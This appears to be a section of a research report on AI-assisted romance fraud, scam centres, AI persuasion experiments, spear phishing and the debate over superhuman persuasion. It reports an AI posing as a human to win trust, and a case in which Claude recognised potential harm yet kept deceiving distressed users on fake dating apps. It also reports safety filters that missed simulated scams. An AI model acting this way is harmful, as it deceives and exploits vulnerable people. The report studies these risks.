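Romance fraud is the best evidence that text from a stranger can lead people to do something ruinous. FBI figures reported by KSL, a Utah broadcaster, in *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* show that losses to romance scams rose by 38% in a year to nearly $1 billion. People over 60 lost more than half of that. A man in Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) lost $800,000 of his retirement savings to a scammer. Reported losses to all scams reached a record $15.9 billion. Neither total shows how much of the money scammers stole with the help of AI.

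The fraud doesn't always require fully deceiving the victim. Linderman (2026), in *She knew he wasn’t real. She was in love with him anyway*, describes Jean Booth, who waited for an online boyfriend she had never met or spoken to by phone, though part of her knew he wouldn't arrive. Hours later he wrote that he was stuck and in danger, and asked her for money again. Suspicion may not end the campaign against someone this attached, so the third row of the repetition table could overstate how well people protect themselves.

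Most of these operations succeed by contacting huge numbers of people. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) reports on Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar. Records he smuggled out show that in one month he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries, using software built on American AI models. If one in 10,000 of them paid (a rate invented for illustration), he would have had five victims that month, but his chance of success with any one person chosen in advance would have been 0.01%.

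Scam centres also choose their victims as they go. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, most of them survivors of trafficking, and five victims. The insiders described dropping people early if they had little money, replied rarely or kept expressing doubts. Those who remain are far more susceptible than the average person, so an attacker can learn little from their high losses about an engineer who never answered the first message.

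### An AI that people thought was human

Gressel and colleagues also ran the published experiment closest to the third case. For a week, 22 volunteers each chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, believing both were human. One was an AI system built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the other was a university employee with six hours of training. The conversations were friendly and not romantic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

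Volunteers trusted the AI more than the human, and 46% (ten people) installed its app, compared with 18% (four people) for the human's. Each volunteer dealt with both partners, so the strength of this evidence depends on how many installed both apps. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time if all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, and about 18% of the time if none of them did.

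The two partners also recommended different apps for different reasons, and one app may have been more appealing. The human partners lacked the months of practice that real scammers have. Volunteers had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, which removed a stranger's hardest step, getting the target to talk. Installing a free app is also a much smaller act than sending one's savings. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that an AI can build trust over a week while posing as a person, but little evidence about how often that trust would lead to a serious loss.

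One volunteer suspected that a partner was an AI because the replies were so kind, asked, and accepted the denial. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. People could apparently recognize the signs once they knew to look, as in the experiments on spotting manipulation, but this did not protect them during the week.

### Operations already using AI

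All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 said that workers in these criminal operations used ChatGPT daily, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages. In the one division the researchers examined closely, 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and building trust, which AI could increasingly do. Senior staff handled the final stage, in which victims hand over large sums, because managers considered it too important to risk automating.

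Cost was another obstacle, because trafficked workers' labour was cheaper than AI models. That may no longer be true. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) found that, in a simulated online environment, medium-sized models with freely available weights could run romance scams for less than a tenth of the cost of human labour. Very small models weren't capable enough. The safeguards of the most advanced commercial models held up, but criminals don't need those models if they can download a suitable one. The estimate is per attempted scam, and real victims might be harder to fool than simulated ones.

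A 2026 case shows that commercial models can still be used in such operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists a network of fake dating apps among examples it describes as notable and not typical. According to KSL, a China-based operation ran more than 20 apps with over 4,700 AI characters, which exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people in two weeks, an average of up to 94 messages per person. CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026) reports that three in four profiles were AI and that the studio hired real people mainly for video calls.

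Users paid to keep chatting, so small payments from many people could make the business profitable. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), notes that Anthropic published no figures for users' losses and that some users in the conversations it sampled revealed serious illness or extreme distress. The operation reached these vulnerable people without having to look for anyone in particular. Claude identified the potential for harm in its internal reasoning but kept playing its character.

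This case seems to conflict with the finding that advanced models' safeguards hold, possibly because each flirtatious message on a dating app looks harmless, while a request to run a whole scam does not. Similarly, when Gressel and colleagues tested three automated filters on 250 simulated scam conversations, the filters flagged a few conversations for harmless remarks and detected none of the fraud.

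Combining people and software seems common. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia, using both an automated chatbot and people who wrote prompts by hand. These cases show that criminals find AI useful, but not that it makes any one victim more likely to pay, because a scam that is cheaper to run can grow even if its success rate falls.

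### Officials, engineers and ordinary-looking requests

There is much less evidence about attackers cultivating a chosen person for access. Claims Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports that accounts probably based in China used OpenAI's models to write emails inviting state-level US officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. The senders were trying to reach people because of their jobs, but an invitation is only the beginning of an attack. They also offered money and a plausible professional reason to reply, so they did not need to use a hidden cue or a painful memory.

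Phishing, in which a message tricks someone into opening a harmful link or giving away a password, has much higher success rates. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) describes a test on 101 volunteers. Personalized emails written entirely by AI got 54% of recipients to click, the same rate as emails by human experts. Ordinary scam emails from online databases got 12%. The AI's emails may also have been better written in other ways, so the gap doesn't show the effect of personalization alone.

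A 54% chance that one person clicks a link is far higher than anything in the research on cues. The difference arises because clicking links is part of an engineer's normal working day, so the engineer doesn't have to want to do harm, feel a strong emotion or overcome any reluctance. For an attacker with a chosen target, disguising the act is probably more effective than creating an urge to commit it. A click is only a first step, though, and security measures such as a second login check can still keep the attacker out.

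### The dispute over superhuman persuasion

All these estimates concern today's systems. Some AI safety writers expect future systems to have superhuman persuasion, the ability to talk people into things more reliably than any human can. If they are right, it could become much easier to move even a single target from an inner state to a harmful act.

One argument is that an AI could persuade most people if it combined the talents of exceptional human persuaders, such as cult leaders, politicians and salespeople. None of them can persuade everyone, but most people may be susceptible to at least one of them.

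How many people an AI could persuade by combining the skills of great persuaders depends on how much those persuaders' audiences overlap. If 20 persuaders can each win over a completely different 3% of the population, an AI with all their skills could persuade 60%. If they all draw on the same especially susceptible 5%, it could persuade no more than 5%. Scammers' early filtering suggests that some people are much easier targets than others, which makes considerable overlap more likely, but nobody has measured it. The AI would also have to work out which approach suited a particular person before they lost patience.

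Sceptics doubt that there is much persuasive talent to combine. They argue that famous politicians usually rose once, in circumstances that suited them, that successful salespeople mostly find the right customers and make many attempts, and that hypnotists do well largely because their subjects want to cooperate. There may therefore be a low limit on how persuasive anyone can be, just as a genius can't play noughts and crosses better than a careful child.

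The fraud evidence supports the point about selection. But the lack of clean evidence for great human persuaders isn't strong evidence that AI can't exceed them. AI has already beaten canvassers and champion debaters in experiments, which makes it superhuman in a literal sense. A system can persuade better than every human and still fail with most people, though, and in those experiments the AI shifted opinions on policy without gaining control over anyone.

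Another sceptical argument is that developers can't train a model to produce deep changes of mind because they have no reliable way to measure them. Clicks, payments and time spent on an app are easier to measure, and Meta has already trained chatbots on predicted user reactions. A fraud business could train a model using payments as the measure of success, so this obstacle is weakest where the harm is financial and there are many targets. For a rare act by one official, there may never be enough examples to learn from.

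Some of the disagreement is about what counts as "persuasion". If it includes bribery, blackmail and fraud, then an AI with money or stolen secrets could certainly get some people to act against their wishes. In an informal test in 2025, a writer for a prediction-market website invited its users to persuade him to settle a bet one way, while he tried to settle it the other way. He had put his chance of giving in at about 20%, but he did so after a month of appeals and about $4,000 in donations to charity. The episode provides little evidence about secret triggers, but it shows how much an offer can add to an argument, though the stakes were low and he had agreed to listen.

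A review of the persuasion literature posted on LessWrong in 2026 concluded that hyper-persuasion of individuals is unlikely to be a serious threat for now. It found that standard sales techniques have small and unreliable effects. Getting someone to agree to a small request first, for instance, accounts for only 2–3% of the variation in whether people agree to a larger one. Opening with an unreasonable request and then retreating to a smaller one made people more likely to say yes, but had no statistically significant effect on whether they followed through.

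That judgment fits the evidence on a chosen person who is healthy and cautious, though averages from brief experiments can't rule out a rare vulnerability. It is less reassuring about large populations, where an attacker needs only the few who respond, or about a chosen person whom an attacker can deceive without changing what that person wants. The review considered long-term dependence on AI companions a more worrying subject for research. People in those relationships keep coming back, so the AI can reach them repeatedly, which most strangers can't do.
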